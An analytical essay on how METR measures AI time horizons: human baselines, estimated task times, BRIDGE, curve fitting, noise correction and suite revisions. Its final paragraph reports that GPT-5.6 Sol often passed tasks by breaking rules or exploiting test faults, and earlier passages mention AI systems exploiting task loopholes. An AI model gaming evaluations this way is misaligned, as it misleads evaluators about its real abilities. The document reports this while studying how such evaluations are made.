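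For METR's baseliners, *a* is 2.55 and *b* is about 0.39. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *a* is 4.1 and *b* is 0.58, so GPT-5 does better on short tasks, but its odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. The two curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 had overtaken the baseliners on all but the longest tasks. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners.

The same calculation gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, but gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Claude Opus 4.5's *a* was only about 0.75 higher than the baseliners', and its *b* was higher by slightly less than 0.02. Dividing the first difference by the second gives almost 39 doublings of a single minute.

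METR has always maintained that its pay scheme made the baseliners look worse than they were, so the post repeats the calculation with stronger people. The original human curve puts success on 16-hour tasks at 22%. Raising that to 50%, while leaving one-minute performance unchanged, reduces the human-relative horizon to 35.9 minutes for Claude and 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Changing only the human performance therefore takes Claude's horizon from a billion times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's to slightly shorter.

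Success rates at ordinary task lengths, calculated from the same curves, are much less dramatic.

| Task length | METR's baseliners | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hypothetical stronger baseliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 53% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 50% |

Claude leads METR's baseliners by 11 to 15 percentage points at every length in the table. The two curves are almost parallel, so a tiny change in either slope can greatly change where they cross. If Claude's *b* had been 0.01 higher, they would have crossed at roughly 90 years instead of 845,000. At 845,000 years (444 billion minutes), each curve predicts only a few successes per million attempts, so the crossing is uninformative about work that anybody could do. The post warns against reading much into the figure.

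The same problem affects forecasts. The post finds that human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. But the formula for human-relative horizons divides by the difference between two slopes, so the horizon rises sharply as that difference approaches zero, even if the AI's success rates are improving steadily. The 1.9-month doubling time therefore partly reflects how close the difference has come to zero.

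The post responds to this by fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, which it interprets as the date when AI will outperform people at every task length. Using data from before Claude Opus 4.5, it puts that date at 2 September 2026 for METR's actual baseliners, 28 December 2026 for people who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, and 16 April 2027 for people who succeed on 80% of them. These dates vary far less than Claude's horizon does. A standard statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola over steady exponential growth, but it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post says the result was sensitive to which AI systems were included.

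The dates still depend on how human success declines on long tasks, which METR's data show least clearly. Because METR paid for at most eight hours, few baseliners could realistically finish a 16-hour task, and the 22% reflects that limit as well as their ability. The human-relative horizon also keeps METR's task lengths, so it still measures length by the times of people who finished. For tasks of up to a few hours, evaluators can avoid the unstable crossing point by reporting human and AI success rates side by side. For longer tasks, they would first have to pay people to keep working.

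## Estimating times for tasks nobody has timed

Evaluators rarely pay anyone to spend more than a day on one task, so the human times for most long tasks are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in METR's suite are estimated. The table combines that figure with METR's January 2026 count of long tasks and with the short SWAA questions, all 66 of which METR timed.

| Tasks in METR's suite, January 2026 | Number | Measured times | Share measured |
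|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA questions | 66 | 66 | 100% |
| Other tasks under eight hours | 131 | about 91 | about 69% |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 31 | 5 | 16% |
| Whole suite | 228 | about 162 | 71% |

METR's previous suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of which had measured times. Adding long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for the best systems. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates these intervals as if every human time were exact, so a task with a guessed time narrows them as much as a task with a measured one.

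Even the five measured times may not be finishing times. The suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, for which eight hours is the time budget, and few attempts at other tasks ran past eight hours. If the five measured times come from the RE-Bench tasks, METR has no measured finishing time for any task it rates at eight hours or more.

### Why long tasks go untimed

Consider a task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. Suppose that METR pays $100 an hour plus the bonuses Witkin describes, that half the baseliners succeed, and that everyone works for the full month. To get three successful times, METR would have to hire six people:

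- wages for six people: $100,200
- success bonuses for three people: $25,050
- a bonus for the fastest: $16,700

One task would cost $141,950, close to the roughly $150,000 that METR had spent on all its baselining by May 2025. Thirty such tasks would cost nearly $4.3 million. A success rate of one half is optimistic, since METR's baseliners managed only 51% on much shorter work. If a quarter succeeded, METR would need twelve people and about $242,000 per task.

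Spending more money doesn't necessarily produce results sooner. A professional who keeps a full-time job and works on the task ten hours a week would need almost four months to put in 167 hours. At the pace METR reported for the period since 2023, the leading time horizon would nearly double in that time.

People also drop out. If one in twenty left on each working day, only about a third would remain after 21 days. People who were making progress would probably be more likely to stay, so even a well-funded study would produce a few finishing times from an unrepresentative group and many censored times from everyone else.

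### Judgement by a researcher or an expert

When METR has no successful baseline, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices, a baseline may be missing because nobody attempted the task or because people attempted it and failed. In the second case, the estimator has some censored times to work from.

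An estimate costs little and can draw on detailed knowledge. Someone who has often used the relevant software can divide the task into steps and judge how long each would take. But it is less clear whose time the estimate describes. METR's measured times are averages over people who succeeded, while an estimator may picture an ordinary engineer and include the false starts of someone who would never have finished. A suite that combines measured and estimated times may therefore be using two definitions of task length.

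The March note also compares the accuracy of estimates and measurements. To find how much baselines vary, METR compared successful attempts by different people at the same task. To test estimates, it used tasks for which a researcher had written down an estimate before baseliners completed them. About 80% of single baselines fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4. A task estimated at two hours could therefore easily take anywhere from 30 minutes to eight hours.

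Those two figures look similar, but METR usually averages several baselines, whose errors partly cancel. In the note's statistical model, errors on a natural-logarithm scale have a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single successful baseline and 1.05 for an estimate, so an estimate carries only a little over half as much information as one such baseline. Averaging three successful baselines divides the 0.78 by the square root of three, giving 0.45. About 80% of such averages would fall within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

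All these figures come from tasks that somebody finished, because an estimate can't be checked without a completion time. Most of those tasks are short, so nobody knows whether estimates for the longest tasks are off by more or less than a factor of 4.

METR expects most of the longest time estimates to be too high. Of the tasks estimated at 16 hours, some may be four-hour tasks overestimated fourfold, and others 64-hour tasks underestimated fourfold. If the suite contains many four-hour tasks and hardly any 64-hour ones, overestimates will outnumber underestimates in this group. METR thinks this probably inflates the 50% time horizons of the most capable systems.

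The argument assumes that researchers are otherwise as likely to guess too high as too low. They may not be, particularly for a task that several people have failed. An estimator who sees how to solve it may not foresee what made those people fail, and would then guess too low. The two errors would push the estimates in opposite directions, and METR's data can't show which is larger without finishing times for long tasks.

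### Times from quality checks

Evaluators usually check that a task works before they use it. METR, for example, confirmed that someone had completed each task. Timing such a run gives estimators a firmer starting point, because at least one person has completed the task.

The run may still be a poor guide to how long a newcomer would take. A checker who wrote the task already knows what it requires, and may know the solution. That knowledge shortens the run, possibly by as much as it did for the maintainers of METR's own code. Stopping to repair faulty instructions or a broken scoring program lengthens the run. Evaluators can't separate these effects with only one run, so they should label a time from a quality check as an estimate.

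Revising a task after a quality check can also make its human time out of date. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed the definitions of 40 tasks but the human times of only 13 of them. It also changed the times of 13 tasks whose definitions stayed the same. METR generally modified or removed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI could easily pass by exploiting a loophole. If a confusing description had slowed the baseliners down, clarifying it would make the old time too long.

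### Time bands

Annotators can choose from a few time ranges instead of naming an exact time. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub, uses four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

Bands are practical for hundreds of tasks, and an annotator who correctly picks one of the two middle bands locates the task more precisely than a typical METR estimate does. In each of these bands, the upper limit is four times the lower one. If a METR estimate is accurate to within a factor of 4 in either direction, the upper limit of its range is sixteen times the lower one. Annotators can, however, pick the wrong band.

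The open-ended top band is a bigger problem. Evaluators need a number for each task to fit a success curve. They can use the logarithmic midpoints of the middle bands, 30 minutes and two hours, but the top band has no midpoint, and a five-hour repair counts the same as a five-week rewrite. Bands therefore suit collections of short tasks, which are also the easiest to time directly. Adding bands for a day, a week and a month would help, but annotators would then need to know roughly how long such work takes, which again depends on having seen somebody finish it.

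### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate a time for any task with a written description. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape among 512 points, some of them noise. Its creator could not afford to time people, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* used four language models to predict how long a median AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to reach five different scores on each problem.

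The models received a full description of the problem, the researcher's equipment and the limit of five scored submissions. They also received programs that AI systems had written for the problem, along with their scores. Their predictions still sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

The creator estimated times for three problems before looking at the models' answers. These estimates were about a third of the models' times for a score of 25%, and about an eighth for a score of 95%. The creator suspects that the models' estimates don't account for what a person can do with weeks to spare, such as simulating extra data or labelling the data by hand. This comparison is between one person's guesses and four models' guesses, and nobody has timed a person on any of the problems.

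The choice between them changes the horizons greatly. With the models' times, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 37.7 hours, whereas METR put it at about 12 hours in March 2026. Rescaling the models' times to match the creator's guesses makes the WeirdML horizons three to eight times shorter, which brings them close to METR's. The creator thinks this agreement with METR is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7. It lengthens because the correction was larger for the harder scores.

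The prompt also told the models to give a very large time if a score seemed impossible or extremely unlikely to achieve. This puts impossible tasks at the long end of the scale, although they have no human completion time. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether a task is impossible or would take a person a year.

In a consistency check, GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator calculated it from the hardest scores than from the easiest ones, and the gap grew after the rescaling. The models' unadjusted times therefore agree better with AI performance than the creator's do. But the models had seen AI-written programs and their scores, so their predictions may partly reflect what is hard for AI systems, which alone could make the AI results look more consistent.

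Liu and colleagues tested language models from two of the same families, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, against human times. They gave each model the task descriptions and some reference times, and asked it to estimate the time in minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates clustered together and barely distinguished the longer time bands. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took. Language models may be more useful for ranking tasks than for timing them. If their error is fairly constant, evaluators could correct it by timing people on a small random sample of tasks.

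### Predicting human time from AI results

Liu and colleagues' own method, BRIDGE, doesn't ask anyone for a time. It uses item-response theory to infer a task's AI difficulty, then converts that difficulty into human time. The probability that a system solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's AI difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. If *θ* is one unit higher than *b*, the probability is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2.

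Liu and colleagues fitted this model to results from METR's 170-task suite and four other benchmarks. They had results for 51% of all possible pairs of system and task, and treated a system as having solved a METR task if it succeeded in at least half its attempts. They then used METR's human times to fit a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept

On this line, each extra unit of AI difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. A task five units harder than a ten-minute task would be predicted to take about ten hours, since 2.26 to the fifth power is about 59.

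The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times. The fit is strong, but the suite's times run from one second to 30 hours, and over so wide a range a strong fit can still leave large errors on individual tasks. For example, if the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale and the errors followed a bell curve, about 80% of the predictions would fall within a factor of 6.5 of METR's time. METR's own estimates do better, at a factor of 4, though some of BRIDGE's apparent error would come from noise in METR's human times.

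BRIDGE predicted times well on benchmarks not used in the calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, its median prediction rose with each of the annotators' time bands, and its predictions matched those bands better than either language model's did. On Cybench, 92.3% of its predictions were between half and twice the time at which the first person solved the challenge in competition.

The Cybench result is less conclusive than it looks. A first-solve time is the fastest competitor's time, whereas METR averages the times of professionals who succeeded. A method that predicted METR-style times perfectly should have given longer times than the competition records, so the close agreement may come from errors that cancel. The predictions also accounted for only 45% of the variation in times, which suggests that many challenges took people similar amounts of time and were easy to predict within a factor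 of two.

A third check, on machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, could hardly have failed. BRIDGE predicted that people need much less time to submit a valid entry than to win a medal. An AI system has to submit a valid entry to win a medal, so it must submit valid entries at least as often as it wins medals.

Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench challenge that no AI system had solved, because BRIDGE can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such tasks. If every system fails a task, a higher difficulty estimate always makes those failures more probable under the statistical model, so only the model's prior assumptions keep the estimate from rising without limit. Evaluators can therefore use BRIDGE to assign times to hundreds of existing tasks that AI systems sometimes solve, but not to determine whether a new task that every system fails would take a person a day or a year.

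Missing results are a smaller problem. When the researchers deleted half of the available results at random, the resulting AI difficulties correlated at 0.97 with the originals. This shows that the difficulties are stable, but not that the line converts them into the right number of hours.

### Rating AI by times inferred from AI

BRIDGE estimates human times from AI results, so using those times to rate AI is circular. A system's 50% horizon is the human time of a task whose difficulty *b* equals the system's ability *θ*. BRIDGE finds this horizon by putting *θ* into the line fitted to METR's tasks. A new benchmark can improve the estimate of *θ*, but it adds no information about how long tasks take people unless someone times people on it.

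BRIDGE's trend can only partly confirm METR's. Liu and colleagues found that horizons double about every six months and describe this as independent support for METR's trend. The rise in ability is partly independent, since it draws on other benchmarks, but the conversion into hours depends on METR's times. Those times imply that human time grows by a factor of 2.26 per unit of ability, so a doubling of human time corresponds to 0.85 units. If they had implied a factor of 3, the same AI results would have given a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

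The researchers also use METR's trend to explain why the line should be straight. They assume that ability rises at a constant rate over time, and METR's trend has the logarithm of the horizon doing the same, so each should be a linear function of the other. Even without this argument, the fit to METR's tasks supports a straight line, but only for the kinds of task in METR's suite.

Circular times can also conceal an AI weakness. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a visual task that takes a person ten minutes is as hard for AI as a software task that takes roughly 7 to 17 hours. BRIDGE learned its conversion from METR's suite, so it would rate the visual task at 7 to 17 hours. An AI's failure on this ten-minute task would then look like a failure on a long one.

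Inferring times this way almost guarantees that AI success will fall as human time rises. Evaluators could avoid this by timing people on a random sample of tasks from every new benchmark. If the sampled tasks fell far from METR's line, the benchmark would need its own conversion, or there might be no conversion that works.

### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR added longer tasks to its measurements in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite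 are estimates.

The leading time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. METR's January figure for the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

Because the longest times are mostly estimates, a consistent error in them would change this trend. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the January suite to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, or about 10.5 months at the new pace. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice as long as they should be relative to its times for shorter tasks, those 10.5 months would include only 1.9 real doublings, and the doubling time would be 5.5 months. If the estimates were half as long as they should be, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. This calculation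 is rough because it compares horizons from two different suites, but a twofold error is well within the error range of METR's earlier estimates.

Other evaluators also rely on estimates. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the company's internal research tasks by estimated hours of human work.

Evaluators can still time people on week-long tasks. Getting three successful completions of a 40-hour task would cost about $34,000, assuming the same pay and success rate as for the month-long task earlier. Estimates vary so much that METR would need about a dozen such tasks, chosen at random, to have a reasonable chance of detecting a consistent twofold error. Timing them all would cost roughly $410,000, less than three times the cost of timing people on a single month-long task.

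## Turning human times and AI pass rates into one number

To find an AI's time horizon, METR runs it on each task several times, usually six or eight, and fits a curve to the results.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful example of this step because METR recalculated its horizon in many different ways. The published figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, based on the enlarged task suite of January 2026, which METR calls Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). Other systems have since overtaken Opus 4.6.

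### The curve and its two parameters

METR's model is

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the AI completes a task, *t* is the task's human time, and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon in the same units. The slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so *p* = σ(0) = 1/2.

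The model is easier to work with in terms of odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (*h*/*t*)^*β* equal to 4 and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

For Opus 4.6, METR gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times as long, so *β* is log 4 divided by log 10.3, or about 0.59. Halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.59, or about 1.5. The predicted success rate is 91% for a 15-minute task, 69% for a three-hour task, 60% for a six-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite.

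Such a gentle decline makes the 50% point hard to locate. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, its horizon would be about 8.5 hours with the same slope, and the 12-hour estimate would be 40% too high.

The slope can also change which system is ahead. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. But Gemini's 80% horizon is 90 minutes, longer than Opus 4.6's. The two curves cross at a little over two hours, so Gemini has the higher predicted success rate on shorter tasks and Opus 4.6 on longer ones.

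*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with exponential decay, a simpler model with no slope to fit. Under exponential decay, an AI has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work, so the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. That would put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The slope lets METR's curve follow a slower decline, but METR has to estimate the slope separately for every AI.

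Two parameters are still too few to describe success at every task length. In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR warned that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the same two parameters determine the whole curve. An AI that improves on very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

The formula also produces a horizon for any success rate, whether or not the data support one. It gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. METR says that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no AI could reach 99% at any length.

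### Fitting the curve and calculating the error margins

For each AI separately, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, each containing one to 20 tasks. An AI that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so 20 related tasks provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A task alone in its family has a weight of 1, while each task in a family of 20 has a weight of 0.22. The family of 20 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as the single task, instead of 20 times. METR reported in its March 2026 note that removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

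METR calculates the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates building a different suite. It draws 79 families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then likewise draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits a new curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the horizons, and the rest form the 95% interval. Any one family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the interval becomes wide when a few families strongly affect the horizon.

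The interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, reported as 5 to 66 hours by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Metavert later read it from the data file as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval extends far above the estimate because the suite contains few tasks that Opus 4.6 reliably fails. Some resamples leave out most of those tasks, and the fitted curve then declines so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. Both published upper limits are more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so they are extrapolations to lengths at which METR has no results.

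### How the 12 hours changes under other choices

The table shows what happens to Opus 4.6's 50% horizon when METR changes one thing at a time.

| Calculation | 50% horizon | Difference from published figure |
|---|---|---|
| First published, before a correction | about 14.5 hours | +21% |
| Published since 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | – |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10.2 to 10.8 hours | −10% to −15% |
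| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 hours | −25% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |

METR lowered the original figure of 14.5 hours because of a mistake in its code. The code scored each curve by how well it matched the data, minus a penalty proportional to *β*², which made the fitted curves flatter than the results supported. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and often use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns.

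Flattening a curve pivots it around the lengths where most of the tasks lie. A strong AI passes most of those tasks, so its curve falls to 50% at a longer length, and flattening makes that length longer still. A weak AI fails most of them, so its curve falls to 50% at a shorter length, which flattening shortens further. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of the newest systems, lowered those of the oldest, and exaggerated the progress between them. Correcting it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9 hours.

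Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve too, and no correction to the code removes that effect. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong. The penalty for a failure is ten times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 50%. Minimising the total penalty therefore produces a flatter curve, with lower predictions for easy tasks and higher ones for very hard tasks.

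METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on trivial tasks had been adding about three hours to the 50% horizon, so it is hard to interpret the 12 hours as a measure of what Opus 4.6 can do on long tasks.

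Giving all the AI systems the same slope reduces the problem, because a system's slips can then do little to flatten its own curve. METR compared the two approaches by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each AI's results on it. The common slope gave the best predictions of all the curves METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, found that a common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and adopted it as their starting point before trying a more flexible curve. With a common slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes. There is a good case for treating that as the main estimate, since the published figure relies on a slope that predicts less accurately.

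The descriptions and solutions of 34 tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite. If Opus 4.6 saw them during training, that could explain the fall to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the 34, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the 34 tasks changes most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%.

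METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench. On four of its machine-learning problems, Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. The goal in these problems is to get the best possible score on some measure of performance, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work. Each RE-Bench task also appears to be its own family, which would give it the maximum weight.

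Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 seems real, but its size depends a good deal on tasks whose human times are time budgets, not finishing times. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's on the full suite, but only about 1.5 times as long on private tasks alone.

Capping human times at eight hours tests whether exaggerated times for the longest tasks cause the high horizons. A few systems still had horizons above eight hours under the cap, which METR found somewhat reassuring. The result does rule out wildly overestimated tasks as the whole explanation. But with the cap, a horizon above eight hours is longer than every task in the data, so it depends entirely on extrapolating the curve. The cap also can't correct the time for a two-hour task that a researcher estimated at six.

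### Why noisy human times inflate the longest horizons

As METR expects, random errors leave the tasks with the longest recorded times disproportionately overestimated. The effect can be large.

Suppose that software tasks typically take an hour, and that the natural logarithms of their true times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of tasks then take between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours. Suppose also that estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low, and that the logarithms of their errors have the standard deviation METR measured, 1.05. The share of the variation in recorded times that reflects real differences between tasks is

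1.5² / (1.5² + 1.05²) = 0.67

If a task's recorded time is an estimate of *R* hours, the best guess at its true time is *R*^0.67 hours. A task estimated at 16 hours would probably take about 6.4 hours. If the 16 hours came instead from three successful baselines, the exponent would be 0.92 and the best guess would be about 13 hours. The correction is therefore largest for tasks with estimated times, which include most of the suite's long tasks.

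A task recorded at 16 hours may take a human only six, but an AI that passes it gets credit for 16. Noise in the recorded times also flattens the fitted curve, because it makes success look less closely related to task length. If a hard task's recorded time is too short, the AI appears to fail at something easy, and if an easy task's recorded time is too long, the AI appears to succeed at something hard. The flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon of most systems and raises the 50% horizon of the strongest.

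METR tried to undo the effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR couldn't remove the errors from the recorded times, so it added more. It made 200 copies of the data for each of several amounts of extra noise, fitted a curve to every copy, and worked out how the horizon changed as the noise increased. It then extended this relationship backwards, past the noise level of the real data, to estimate the horizon with no noise.

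METR assumed that the relationship has the form

horizon with extra noise = published horizon × *e*^(*cλ*)

where *λ* is the amount of noise added, as a multiple of what METR thinks the data already contain, and *c* describes how strongly the horizon responds. At *λ* = 0, the formula gives the published figure. At *λ* = −1, the existing noise would be gone. For Opus 4.6, the results imply that *c* is about 0.45. Doubling the noise would multiply the horizon by 1.57, to almost 19 hours, and removing the noise would divide it by the same factor, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

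METR repeated the correction with other curves. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Another, the Weibull curve, comes from survival analysis and treats an AI's failure like a death, which becomes more likely as the task goes on.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
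| Success limited to 99.5% | about 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

Before the correction, the choice of curve changes the result by more than three and a half hours. Afterwards, the four results for all tasks differ by at most about an hour. The common slope hardly changes, which suggests that much of the inflation in the published figure comes from noise flattening the curve that METR fits to Opus 4.6 alone.

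This agreement makes seven or eight hours a more plausible central estimate than 12, although the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Reversing the largest increase would reduce the horizon to 4.8 hours. METR therefore says it can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

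SIMEX also assumes that errors are independent from task to task. If METR's researchers consistently guess too low on long tasks, as they might when they overlook what made people fail, the correction would move the horizon in the wrong direction. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis does not settle this, because it measures how much uncertainty the human times add, finding that confidence intervals widen by 14%, while SIMEX estimates how far errors in those times have shifted the central figure.

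Correcting for noise would slow the trend slightly, because it takes more than four hours off the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but has little effect on the horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and the published figure for Opus 4.6 is 7.5 doublings above that. Removing the noise leaves 6.8 doublings over the same period, which makes the doubling time about a tenth longer.

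### What changed when METR changed the tasks

In its March note, METR named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about the analysis. The January 2026 revision provides direct evidence of this, because METR re-estimated the horizons of older systems on a suite with 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 altered. METR reported these changes when it introduced TH1.1, before it corrected the regularisation mistake.

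| AI system | 2025 suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Most of the new values lie well inside the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old interval ran from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, is an exception. This exception is more surprising than it looks, because the bootstrap simulates drawing a completely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

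GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the 2025 suite, and 59 times as long on TH1.1. OpenAI released the two systems 21 months apart, so the apparent doubling time between them was 5.2 months on the 2025 suite and 3.6 months on TH1.1. Across all the systems released since 2023, the doubling time differed less between the suites, falling from 165 days to 131.

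METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but it attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. Chance alone can change a model's horizon considerably. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 2025 tasks with the new software, the model's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, a 34% increase, though METR found no statistically significant difference in its scores. Some of GPT-5's 55% increase may also be due to chance.

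METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without strict selection rules. Its January note on the method's limits suggests how this could happen. METR mostly builds tasks that current AI systems can't do but might manage within a year or two. A short task is then more likely to enter the suite if it is hard for AI, so older systems will look weaker on it than they would on a random task of the same length. METR says it tries to make tasks equally fair to people and AI but accepts that this selection may occur.

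Comparisons on the same suite are more reliable than comparisons across suites, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every system's horizon. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The revision also suggests that a trend line joining horizons from two suites can show a jump or a slowdown caused by the change in tasks.

### Reaching the end of the suite

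Locating an AI's 50% point requires some tasks that the AI usually passes and others that it usually fails. No task in TH1.1 took people more than 30 hours, and Metavert notes that only five took 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few to locate a horizon at these lengths. Suppose each of five 16-hour tasks is equally likely to be one an AI can do or one it can't. The AI will pass between one and four of them about 94% of the time. With Opus 4.6's slope, a 20% pass rate at 16 hours corresponds to a horizon of about an hour and a half, and an 80% pass rate corresponds to a horizon of 165 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range, but that narrowing depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If an AI passed every task in the suite, its horizon would have no upper limit, because a larger *h* would always fit the results better.

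METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated a month after its introduction. In May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, METR reported this as "at least 16 hours". The same day, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours to its results page.

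With so few informative tasks, the way individual attempts are counted can also determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often passed tasks by breaking the rules or exploiting faults in the test. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the results a robust measurement and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

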